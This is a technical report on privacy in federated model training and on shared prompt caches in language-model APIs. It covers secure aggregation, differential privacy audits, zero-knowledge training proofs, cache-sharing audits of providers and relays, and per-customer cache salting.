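The masks cancel when the masked numbers are added together. In practice, the firms draw the masks from a huge range, so each masked number looks random. The software also needs a way to remove the masks left over when a participant drops out partway through a round.

According to Pasquini and colleagues, secure aggregation is meant to protect participants in two ways. Adding many model updates together obscures what any one of them reveals, and if something sensitive does show up in the total, the server cannot tell whose update it came from. Both protections depend on the number of participants. If only two firms take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum and obtain the other's.

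### How a dishonest server could defeat it

Pasquini and colleagues showed in 2021 that a dishonest server could get around secure aggregation. The cryptography assumes that the server has no influence over the numbers the participants add up. In federated training it does, because each participant computes its update from weights the server sends. By sending different versions of the model to different participants in the same round, the server could learn one participant's update from the total. The attack worked with any number of participants, and it would have worked even with a flawless secure aggregation protocol, because the fault lay in the way secure aggregation was combined with federated training.

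*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends making sure that every participant received the same model. Newer designs build in this check. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), the joint model comes with an authentication code, a short value calculated from the weights, and participants who see different codes stop training. *NOMAI* (2026) divides the work among committees that compare their copies of the weights before computing anything. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers that each calculate the new model and compare its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with those of the others.

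These designs still assume that some party is honest. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or more servers and assumes that at least one follows the rules. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) constrains the server with signed messages, but assumes that the participants' first exchange of keys was honest. Comparing copies of the model also doesn't help if the server sends everyone the same manipulated version, a threat that other researchers have studied.

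### What a participant still sees

Each participant receives the joint model, usually in every round, and can run membership tests on its weights with the same full access that Ran and colleagues had to their adapters. The PRoVeFL paper also warns that a participant may learn about the others from the changes between successive versions. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the joint model is its intended output. A law firm in the group of 40 might find signs that the others' contracts contain a certain clause, though it would struggle to tell which firm had used it.

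The server operator normally has a copy of the finished model too. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) lists the risk that the operator will pass it on or sell it without the participants' consent.

### Differential privacy for a whole participant

In federated training, the natural unit for differential privacy to protect is everything one participant supplied. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) describes the usual method, which treats each participant's whole update as DP-SGD treats the gradient of a single example. The system limits the length of each update, then adds noise to the sum. The limit on a participant's influence is the same however many records it has, so a clinic with 200 patients and a hospital with 200,000 get the same guarantee.

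*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a per-record privacy guarantee would not protect, for example, the share of an organization's records that fall into a sensitive category.

This protection reduces accuracy more in small groups. The noise in the sum stays the same size however many participants there are, so after averaging it is 100 times larger with ten hospitals than with 1,000. Federated training was developed largely for phones, where hundreds of thousands of people may take part, and a group of 40 law firms would lose much more accuracy to get a strong guarantee.

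### Measuring the leak during training

The proved ε for a participant is often too large to mean much, so researchers have tried to measure how much actually leaks. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) does this with a made-up participant that holds a single canary. A program adjusts the canary until the update it causes is as different as possible from everyone else's. The system then runs practice rounds that leave the model unchanged, with a coin flip deciding whether the canary takes part in each. A test on the noisy sum tries to detect the canary, and its success rate gives a per-round ε. An accountant program then combines the rounds into a total.

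For a model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the proved ε was 50 and the measured ε was about 6. In realistic settings, the measured value for a single round was four to five times lower than the theoretical value. The test assumes that the server is honest and that the made-up participant can choose its data but cannot tamper with its update. With 100 practice rounds, the test's estimate for a round cannot exceed 3.89, however much the round leaks.

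Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, needed no practice rounds. They added 1,000 canary participants to a normal training run, each of which always sent the same randomly chosen update. In a model with millions of weights, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular. Andrew and colleagues measured this with the cosine, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a canary that took no part, the cosine with the finished model follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of

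1 / √d

where d is the number of weights. With 4.1 million weights this is about 0.0005. The researchers therefore knew how absent canaries would score without training another model, and the gap between that curve and the scores of the planted canaries gave them an estimate of ε.

They trained a word-prediction model on posts by 341,000 users of Stack Overflow, each of whom took part in one round. The canaries lowered its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Andrew and colleagues made one estimate for an observer who sees only the final model, and another for an observer who sees the change in every round:

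| Proved ε | Estimated ε, every round visible | Estimated ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (no noise) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

These estimates are for one strong test, and other tests could give higher values. One estimate is above the proved value. The encouraging estimates in the last column apply to people who see only the finished model. Organizations that train together normally receive the model in every round, so the middle column is closer to their situation. They also take part repeatedly, and the estimates rose sharply when Andrew and colleagues let each canary take part up to eight times.

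*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026), a newer audit from Meta, studied a method that produces synthetic text instead of a jointly trained model. The server circulates a list of candidate texts, each participant votes for those closest to its own records, and the server sees only a noisy tally. The auditors replaced 64 of 8,192 candidates with probes designed to attract a canary's votes. The proved limit on ε was 1.695. The best attack measured an ε of 0.56 with real users' reviews as canaries, 0.68 with their tweets, and about 1.1 with random strings. Unusual data therefore comes much closer to the proved limit than ordinary text does. The audit took a million simulated trials for each case, which Aketi and colleagues consider too much computation for a live system.

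### Checking a fact about data nobody may see

Differential privacy works only if every update is within the length limit. A participant that ignored the limit could also pull the joint model toward its own data, and secure aggregation would hide this from the others. Suppose a firm's update consists of two numbers, 3 and 4, so its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the agreed limit is 6, the other firms want to confirm that the update is within it without seeing the two numbers.

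The firm can start by publishing a commitment, which is a hash of its update combined with a long random number. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that a commitment should be binding, meaning the firm cannot change the content afterward, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the content from it. The commitment does not reveal the length of the update, but it fixes which update any later check is about.

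**Computing on secret shares.** The firm can split each number into random-looking parts that add up to it, such as 3 = 58 − 55 and 4 = −21 + 25, and send one part of each to two computers run by different organizations. Neither computer can work out the update from its own parts, but together they can check whether 3² + 4² is less than 6² and reveal only the answer, "yes". VeilTune uses this method, called secure multi-party computation. Each computer can add shares on its own, but the two must exchange messages to multiply them, which makes large calculations slow. The operators can also recover the update if they pool their shares.

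The U.S. government's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing* is a demonstration tool for a simple audit between two parties. One has a model's results, and the other has sensitive personal data. Together they calculate how well the model performs for each group of people, without either seeing the other's individual records.

**Zero-knowledge proofs.** The firm can also do the work alone and publish a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is "I know two numbers that match this commitment, and the sum of their squares is at most 36." Scaramuzza and colleagues write such statements as

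C(x, w) = y

where C is the calculation, broken down into additions and multiplications, x is what everyone knows (the commitment and the limit), w is the secret (the 3, the 4 and the random number) and y is the public result, "true".

Modern proofs are short because two different polynomials (expressions such as 3b + 4b²) of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The prover turns every step of the calculation into one long polynomial and commits to it, and the checker asks for its value at a few random points. If the checker picks a point at random from p possible values, a false polynomial passes with a probability of at most d/p, which is about one in 10⁷⁰ for a degree of one million and about 10⁷⁶ possible values. The checker does little work, but the prover may have to do an enormous amount.

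Checking the length of a hidden update is manageable. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a participant proves that the length of its update lies between two limits. For a small image-recognition network with about two million weights, the proof takes 26 seconds on an ordinary processor or 2.6 seconds on a GPU. The time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so an update for a model with a billion weights would need roughly 20 minutes on the GPU.

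### Tying an audit to the original data

Many audits happen long after training. Suppose several banks jointly train a model that judges creditworthiness, and a year later a rejected applicant asks which bank's data led to the decision. The banks could investigate using secret shares of their data, but one of them might enter a cleaned-up version instead of the data used in training.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that checks whether the data and model used in an audit match those used in training and prediction. During training, each data owner commits to its dataset, and the computers doing the training commit to the finished model. The owners and the computers sign these commitments, which together form a receipt. The recipient of each prediction gets a longer receipt that also covers the input and the answer. In an audit, the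 data owners enter their data and the model again as secret shares. Arc checks them against the receipt, runs the agreed analysis and reveals only its result. If an input does not match, Arc identifies the party that supplied it.

The check uses the same fact about polynomials. Arc treats a dataset x₁, x₂, …, x_n as the polynomial

g(b) = x₁b + x₂b² + … + x_n bⁿ

and the owner commits to it. At the audit, the computers pick a random b and calculate g(b) from the shares, which takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers. The owner must then prove that the committed polynomial has the same value at b. If the original data was (3, 4) and b is 10, the value is 430. A bank that entered (3, 5) would produce 530. A random number added to both sides keeps the value itself secret.

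Earlier systems recomputed a hash of all the data on secret shares, which is much slower. The table gives the times for complete training runs on three computers in a local network, assuming that all three follow the protocol:

| Task | Weights in the model | Training on secret shares | Added by Arc | Added by recomputing hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes |
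| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 431,000 | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| Question answering (BERT, a 2018 language model) | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

The figures for BERT are extrapolations for a single pass over 2,500 examples, which takes minutes on an ordinary GPU. Arc's check adds little overhead, so the main obstacle is training on secret shares. Defending against computers that actively cheat takes more resources, and Lycklama and colleagues considered BERT infeasible in that setting over a long-distance network. The applicant's receipt is 720 bytes, regardless of model size.

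Arc can show whether similar people get similar answers, which parts of an application mattered most, and which training records influenced a decision. Because the last analysis identifies individual records, Lycklama and colleagues warn that the parties should choose carefully which analyses to permit. Naming only the bank that supplied those records would reveal less.

### Proving a property of hidden data and weights

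*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of secret sharing and suits a provider that holds all the training data itself. The provider publishes commitments to its data and weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and the provider returns the result with a proof that it used the committed versions.

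Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision the classifiers lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers estimated what several audits would cost at cloud-computing prices:

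| Question | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a given film lower than it should? (rough answer) | $0.42 |
| The same question, answered to within 1% | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training images resemble a copyright holder's picture? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456 |

The last audit takes the most computation because it requires training the model twice. ZkAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally cannot hide the training procedure either, because the checker needs to know which calculation the proof covers.

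### How far this is from current language models

A proof about using a model covers one pass through the network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and many steps involve chance. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves each step and merges the proofs into one short proof. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, proving one step took almost 15 minutes. Another 2024 system, Confidential-DPproof, can prove that a trainer added the noise that differential privacy requires. It took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and the auditor had to stay online throughout.

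*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gets further than earlier work by proving only the training of a small adapter. One training step takes about 17 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31 seconds at rank 16, so 10,000 steps at rank 8 would take almost two days to prove. A laptop can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how a finished model performs and does not cover its training. The provider commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the provider proves the model's loss on them. Because the weights are fixed before the provider sees the passages, it cannot tune the model to the test. For a passage of 512 tokens, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. The researchers estimated these times by adding up benchmarks of the separate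 operations on made-up numbers, and a complete run might be slower.

Liang and colleagues suggest using the proved loss on a single passage as a sign of memorization. This could matter to the law firm, because most services no longer return the loss on a given text. However, the firm would have to show the provider the passage, and a low loss would be no stronger evidence than in any other membership test.

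*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies proofs about single answers to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, though the computation remains very heavy. DeepSeek-V3 is almost 8,000 times as large as the biggest model in Lycklama and colleagues' tests and about 190,000 times as large as ZkAudit's image classifier. It was also trained on trillions of tokens, and the computation needed to prove ordinary training grows with every step. Nobody has published a proof of a complete training run for a language model of this size. Confidential hardware needs less computation but requires trusting the chip maker.

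### What the proofs leave open

A commitment prevents a participant from changing its data later, but it does not show that the data is genuine or complete. A law firm could commit to invented contracts, or leave out embarrassing ones, and every later proof would still be valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data, which someone has manipulated to make the model misbehave. Participants in a joint model would need other evidence about each dataset, such as an inspection by someone allowed to read it.

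The auditors must also choose the right property to check. An update can be within the length limit and still teach the model something harmful. In ZkAudit's copyright audit, a program decides which pictures count as similar, and a copied picture that the program fails to recognize passes with a valid proof. A bank's model might treat two groups equally on the measure the auditors chose but unequally on another. Choosing the measure usually requires some knowledge of the data and of how it could go wrong, but the participants in a joint model cannot look at most of that data.

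## Detecting prompt caches shared between customers

A proof about a model's data or weights does not cover the service that runs the model. The service's prompt cache can reveal to one customer what another has sent, even if the provider never trains on either customer's data.

A customer can test for shared prompt caches with two accounts of its own. The result can be much more conclusive than a search for traces of training data, because anyone can send a service a text that nobody has sent before and compare the response with the response to a text sent a moment ago. The equivalent comparison for training data requires the same model trained without a given record, which nobody outside the provider can obtain.

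### Why a familiar beginning gets a faster answer

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of its answer. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. In nearly all chat models, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. A service that has stored the keys and values for the first 3,000 tokens of a prompt can therefore reuse them for any prompt that begins with the same 3,000 tokens, and start processing at token 3,001.

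Suppose the law firm's standing instructions take up 3,000 tokens and each contract another 1,000. The service processes 4,000 tokens for the first contract of the morning but only 1,000 for the next one, so the next answer starts sooner. The match has to be exact from the first token onward. If someone changes a word in the opening line of the instructions, the service has to recompute the keys and values from that word on. OpenAI requires a matching beginning of at least 1,024 tokens on its newer models. It keeps the keys and values for at least 30 minutes by default and does not store the text in the cache.

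Replies to cached prompts can be much faster than replies to uncached ones. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, sent the same 5,000-token prompt 25 times in a row to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Nineteen replies took between 0.076 and 0.280 seconds, and the other six took less than 0.04. The service probably spread the requests over several machines with separate caches, so only some reached a machine that had already cached the prompt.

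Many services' replies also include a count of the tokens read from the cache, because cached tokens cost less, so the customer doesn't need to time anything.

### What a shared cache gives away

The cache scope is the group whose requests may reuse each other's cache entries. It can be a user, a workspace (a subdivision of an organization's account), an organization or everyone. If each customer has its own cache, a customer can infer from a fast reply only that it has sent the text before. If everyone shares one cache, a customer that gets a fast reply or a cached-token count above zero for a text it has never sent can infer that someone else recently sent a text with the same beginning.

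Whether a cache hit matters depends on the text. A hit on the published instructions of a popular coding tool reveals nothing, because thousands of people send them. But Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that if a rival of the law firm obtained what looked like a leaked copy of the firm's instructions, a hit would show that the copy was genuine. A hit could also show that a confidential template is in use, or that someone is working on a particular document. It does not name the sender, but in a small group of customers the rival could often guess.

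*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) summarizes published work that has also recovered the text of prompts this way. Gu and colleagues did not manage this in practice on the commercial services they tested in 2024.

### An audit in which the researchers play both customers

Gu and colleagues at Stanford University investigated which commercial services cached prompts and who shared the cache. They acted as both customers, using accounts they had opened themselves. Account A sent a prompt, and then account B sent a prompt with the same beginning. The null hypothesis was that account A's prompts had no effect on how quickly the service answered account B.

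Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, or about one token per letter. The researchers limited every answer to one token, so the response time was almost entirely prompt processing time. They collected two sets of 250 response times in random order. For one set, account B sent a prompt that began with text account A had just sent. For the other, they sent a completely new prompt. If the null hypothesis is true, the service has to process every prompt from the start, and both sets of times come from the same distribution.

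The researchers compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which does not assume that the times follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. This is useful because network delays can produce a few very slow replies. The test looks for the largest gap between two curves:

D = max over t of [ F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) ]

F_hit(t) is the share of possible cache hits that came back within t seconds, and F_miss(t) is the same share for the new prompts. If 180 of the 250 possible hits but only 50 of the 250 new prompts came back within 0.3 seconds, the gap at t = 0.3 is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. With 250 response times in each set, chance would produce a gap of 0.27 or more in only about one in 100 million audits.

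Gu and colleagues set their threshold at 10⁻⁸ and lowered it further when they ran several tests on one service. Such a low false positive rate suits an audit that may end in a public accusation. It also lets auditors rely on a positive result without estimating how many services share their caches.

The audit had four levels, and a service reached the next one only if the researchers had detected caching at the one before:

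| Level | Who sends the two prompts | How the prompts compare | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same user | Identical | The service caches prompts |
| 2 | The same user | First 95% the same | It reuses a shared beginning |
| 3 | Two users in one organization | First 95% the same | Colleagues share a cache |
| 4 | Users in different organizations | First 95% the same | All customers share a cache |

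Account A sometimes had to send its prompt more than once, because a service may run many machines with separate caches. At the last three levels, the researchers tried one request, then five, then 25. With 25 requests, a test used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

The design exposes no outside customer because the researchers tested only for texts they had written themselves. The chance that two of their random prompts would share the first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵, so a match with a stranger's prompt was practically impossible. A positive result shows only that one customer's requests can affect another's response times. As with membership inference, the same measurement would become an intrusion if the tester used somebody else's text.

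### What the audit found in 2024

The researchers tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and at seven of these all customers shared a cache for at least one model:

| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| All customers | Azure and OpenAI (an embedding model); Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate (Llama models) |
| One organization | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku); OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
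| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together AI; Azure (GPT-4o mini) |

OpenAI appears twice because its embedding model shared caches between organizations and its chat model did not. A customer that had tested only the chat model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the embedding model. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the audit found the level of sharing described in the companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the method works.

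The 250 samples were necessary because a single response time is weak evidence. Gu and colleagues measured how well a single time separated likely cache hits from misses, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The score was around 0.8 for most services. It fell toward 0.5 when the researchers shortened the prompts well below 1,000 tokens.

The audit also revealed how OpenAI's embedding model processes text. A service can reuse its processing of the beginning of a prompt with a different ending only if the model processes each token without using later ones. Chat models generally work this way, but embedding models may not. OpenAI had not published which design it used, but the researchers could infer it from the response times.

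In October 2024, the researchers reported their findings to every provider where they had detected caching, and gave each at least 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The table therefore describes providers' caching in 2024 and is not a sound basis for choosing a provider today.

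### How a negative result can be wrong

The threshold of 10⁻⁸ limits false alarms but not the chance of missing a cache that customers share, and the audit contains clear examples of how such misses can happen.

An audit can miss a shared cache when a request fails to find stored results that exist. When account A sent its prompt once to the OpenAI embedding model, the test across organizations gave a p-value of about 0.4, which is consistent with no sharing. The p-value was still around 0.1 or 0.2 with five requests, but fell to about 10⁻¹⁹ with 25. An auditor who stopped at five would have missed that the service shared its cache among all users.

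OpenAI's documentation gives several reasons why a request may fail to reuse a cached prompt. Each machine holds its own entries, and once similar requests exceed about 15 a minute, some may go to another machine. Entries also expire, and a change in settings or tool descriptions alters the beginning of the prompt. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* describes a tool that compares a customer's request with an earlier response to that customer and helps explain why the new request reused less than expected. A tester can use it to help confirm that caching works within one account before comparing two.

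A cache hit can also occur without a measurable gain in speed. DeepSeek had announced that it cached prompts, and its replies included the number of cached tokens, which Gu and colleagues used to confirm that they had produced hits. Yet response times for hits and misses did not differ significantly. The token counts agreed with DeepSeek's statement that each user had a separate cache. For the other providers in the bottom row of the table, a negative result could mean no caching or caching that the test could not detect.

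Other customers' traffic makes timing even less reliable. Abu Bakar measured this by sending only prepared test prompts to a server that real users were using throughout. The server ran vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Without added traffic, it answered the cached prompt faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs. With two programs sending a steady stream of other requests, it did so in only 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The average difference in response time fell from 0.78 to 0.21 standard deviations, and adding more traffic changed the results little.

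If the response times followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations would give a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of about 0.30, which would just pass Gu and colleagues' threshold with 250 samples. A difference of 0.21 would give a gap of about 0.08 and fail by a wide margin. An audit of the same server could therefore find a shared cache when traffic is light and miss it when traffic is heavy. The drop also appeared on a pair of machines running one model together, but small trials with another program, SGLang, were inconclusive.

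Cached-token counts avoid most of this noise, but on its newer models OpenAI counts the tokens it bills at the lower price. It warns that this price does not guarantee that a request reused stored results or ran faster. Likewise, a count of zero does not prove that the cache had no effect on the response time.

### Why relays undo the separation

If a provider gives each organization a separate cache, it treats a relay with a single account as one organization. All the relay's customers can then end up in the same cache, even though the provider's separation works as designed.

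Between November 12 and December 8, 2025, Fahey (2026, *CacheProbe*) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks for prompt caches shared between customers. Fahey reached each model in three ways: directly, through the relay OpenRouter in its default mode, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own account at the provider. For each route, Fahey sent 250 pairs of requests from a single account and 250 pairs in which the two requests came from different accounts.

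The prompts were again random letters, 4,096 tokens long, with the first 3,891 the same. Fahey looked for a difference in response times, using Gu and colleagues' threshold, and for cached tokens in the replies. The table gives the results for two different accounts:

| Provider | Directly | OpenRouter's default mode | OpenRouter with own provider accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached tokens in 100% of requests | No sharing detected |
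| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear time difference (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached tokens in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

The Fireworks result suggests progress since 2024, when Gu and colleagues found that all Fireworks customers shared a cache, although Fahey tested a different model. OpenAI's 4.8% is below the 50% that Fahey required to count as detection. Fahey still treats it as a leak, which is reasonable because an account should never get a cache hit from random text that another account sent. OpenAI's routing between machines could explain why these hits were so rare.

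Response times were also misleading for Groq. When one account sent its own prompts to Groq again directly, the replies reported cached tokens but took longer on average than replies to new prompts. Through OpenRouter, the cached-token counts showed sharing between accounts in every case, but the difference in response times was too small to pass the threshold, so an audit based only on response times would have missed the sharing.

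Fahey reported the findings to OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but did not respond after Fahey granted it. OpenRouter's documentation page *Prompt Caching* explains how it sends a customer's later requests to the same provider to get more cache hits, and how to read the cached-token count, but does not describe any separation between the caches of OpenRouter's own customers.

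A relay's customers also depend on every provider behind it. In November 2026, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. It did so after the security company Dragos planted about two million fake secrets in prompts, according to Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026).

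### A check with four requests

Sun and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, developed a shorter test that relies on cached-token counts. It uses two accounts, A and B, and a new random text that is long enough for the provider to cache. The table shows the counts for three possible outcomes, using 1,408 cached tokens, the number the researchers saw with OpenAI's models:

| Request | Shared cache | Separate caches | Inconclusive |
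|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the new text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 | 0 |
| A sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 | 0 |
| B sends an unrelated new text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's request with the same text tests whether the two customers share a cache, and the other requests are controls. A's repeat shows that the provider stored the text and that a request could still find it. Without this check, zero cached tokens for B could mean either separate caches or a failed lookup. B's unrelated text shows that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every request, which it might do if all requests began with the same hidden instructions.

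The researchers also called a result inconclusive if the service changed models, retried a request or returned an error partway through. Even a valid negative result has a small chance of being wrong. Sun and colleagues note that B's request can create a cache entry. If A's first request failed to create one, A's repeat might read B's entry, making a shared cache look like two separate ones. Repeating the whole check with fresh text reduces the chance of drawing the wrong conclusion.

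Counts were a sensible choice because response times did little better than chance at separating hits from misses (AUC 0.518) in 380 older measurements labeled by Sun and colleagues. Those measurements did not isolate the time to the first token, so a careful timing test might still work.

### Where relays lose track of the customer

Sun and colleagues used the check on five open-source programs that companies install to run their own relays: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, Sub2API and LiteLLM. In each, they set up two customers who reached OpenAI and Anthropic through one provider account that the researchers owned. All five exposed cache hits between the two customers with both providers, although Anthropic caches prompts only when a request asks for it.

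To address the possible objection that their setup was careless, the researchers checked each program's default behavior in its code. By default, all five programs choose a provider account without regard to which customer sent the request. Three choose again for every request, so an operator that buys more accounts may spread each customer's prompts over more caches without separating customers from one another. All five can tie a customer to a separate account, but the operator has to set this up.

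If a provider shared one cache among all its customers, tests through a relay would also come back positive, even if the relay were not at fault. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues repeated Fahey's comparison on one OpenRouter route. In the default mode, account B read account A's cache entries in five of five trials. With separate provider accounts, B read A's entries in none of five trials, while A could still read its own each time. A cache open to all the provider's customers would have produced hits in both cases.

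They also tested exactly when the separation fails. In 15 randomly ordered trials at one provider, they varied the provider account and a label sent with each request that affects where the provider looks for cached results. B read A's entries in all five trials where A and B had the same account and label, and in none of the ten where either differed. If the account and label had no effect, a difference this clear between two groups of five would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

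The software between the customer and the provider can remove such a label. In Sub2API, the code for one kind of model gave each customer a separate label, but the code for another passed on whatever label the customer had sent, so two customers who sent the same label shared a cache. In another experiment, requests went through two relays, and the second overwrote the label that identified the original customer, so customers again shared a cache. This experiment had only one trial per setup with a real provider, but it shows why a relay that labels each customer separately cannot guarantee separation if it sends requests through another relay.

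Large relays also face a shortage of separate provider accounts. If a relay has more customers than separate caches, some customers must share one unless the provider offers a finer division. Cache sharing therefore often results from how relays buy capacity, and even a careful operator can't always avoid it.

### How common the sharing is on OpenRouter

To estimate how many popular models are affected, Sun and colleagues listed the closed chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 by volume between July 26 and August 1, 2026. There were 28, chosen before the researchers knew any cache results. They ran the four-request check with one pair of accounts:

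| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| One account read the other's cache entries on at least one route | 12 |
| No cross-account reads on the route tested | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 11 |
| Not tested | 4 |

The 12 models with cross-account reads carried 33.7% of the combined volume of all 28 models and 7.1% of OpenRouter's total. These percentages measure how popular the affected models are, not the share of requests that were open to other customers. OpenRouter can send requests for the same model along several routes, and the researchers did not know how much traffic each one carried.

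The 11 inconclusive results make it hard to estimate how common shared caches are. Of the 13 models with a clear result, 12 had a shared cache, but this does not show that more than 90% of models do. Positive results may be easier to obtain, because a route on which caching works reliably is more likely to pass the controls. Counting the inconclusive results as negative would be a mistake in the other direction, giving a rate of only half the models tested.

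Sun and colleagues found four independent relays whose software they could identify and where they could open two accounts. Three shared cache entries between customers. The fourth kept entries separate when tested in one direction, and the test in the other direction was inconclusive. On the two relays running Sub2API, hits between accounts appeared in only two of nine valid trials on one and one of eight on the other.

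Intermittent cache sharing is hard to rule out. If each trial has a one-in-eight chance of revealing it and the trials are independent, ten trials would all miss it about 26% of the time. A tester would need 23 trials to reduce that chance below 5%. Several checks at different times of day would be more informative than many in one minute, because consecutive requests may follow the same route.

The result applies only to the route the tester used. The law firm reaches its model through the contract-review vendor, so testing with two accounts at the model provider would not show whether the vendor's customers share a cache. The firm would need two accounts with the vendor, whose software may not display cached-token counts. Without those counts, the firm would have to rely on response times, which include the vendor's own processing and are easier to misread. The vendor can run the four-request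 check much more easily, using two test customers on its own system, and give the firm the four counts.

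## Keeping customers' prompt caches apart

A provider or relay can stop one customer from detecting another's cached prompts by giving each customer separate cache entries. It must then reprocess popular text, such as the instructions of a widely used coding tool, for each customer. Several research designs are meant to keep some of the sharing without customers noticing, but a proof from November 2026 shows that there is a limit to how well any of them can work.

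### How a salt separates cache entries

Serving software cuts a prompt into blocks of a fixed number of tokens, 16 in vLLM, and stores the results for each block under a cache key. The key is a hash of the text. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the usual rule as

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

where H is the hash function. Each key depends on the one before it, so it stands for the whole prompt up to that point. The law firm's 3,000 tokens of standing instructions fill 187 whole blocks. Any two requests that begin with them have the same first 187 keys, and the server can reuse its work on 2,992 tokens. The next block mixes the last eight tokens of the instructions with the start of the contract, so from there on the keys differ.

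Nothing in this calculation depends on who sent the text. If another customer sends the same instructions, its request produces the same keys and finds the firm's entries. A salt prevents this. It is an extra value σ, different for each customer, that the server adds to the first block:

h₀ = H(σ, tokens of block 0)

Every later key inherits the difference, so two customers who send identical prompts share no keys, but each can still reuse its own entries. Addagada's design, KVGov, calculates σ from the customer's ID and a secret on the server, using a keyed hash (HMAC) that nobody can compute without the secret. In Addagada's test, this added about 1.3 microseconds per request, while caching a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens cut the wait for the first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. Salting takes almost no computation, but customers lose the time they would have saved by reusing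 each other's entries.

vLLM accepts a salt with each request but does not add one by default. According to Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, the option followed the disclosure of a registered security vulnerability in 2025. A company that runs vLLM for several customers has to supply the salts itself.

Some applications use semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. Salts do not keep customers apart in these caches, because a salt does not make two questions less similar. Addagada recommends a separate index for each customer.

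### The scopes that providers document

Commercial providers draw the boundary around some unit of the customer's account. The table shows the current boundaries:

| Service | Who can share a cache | According to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | One organization, within one processing region | OpenAI |
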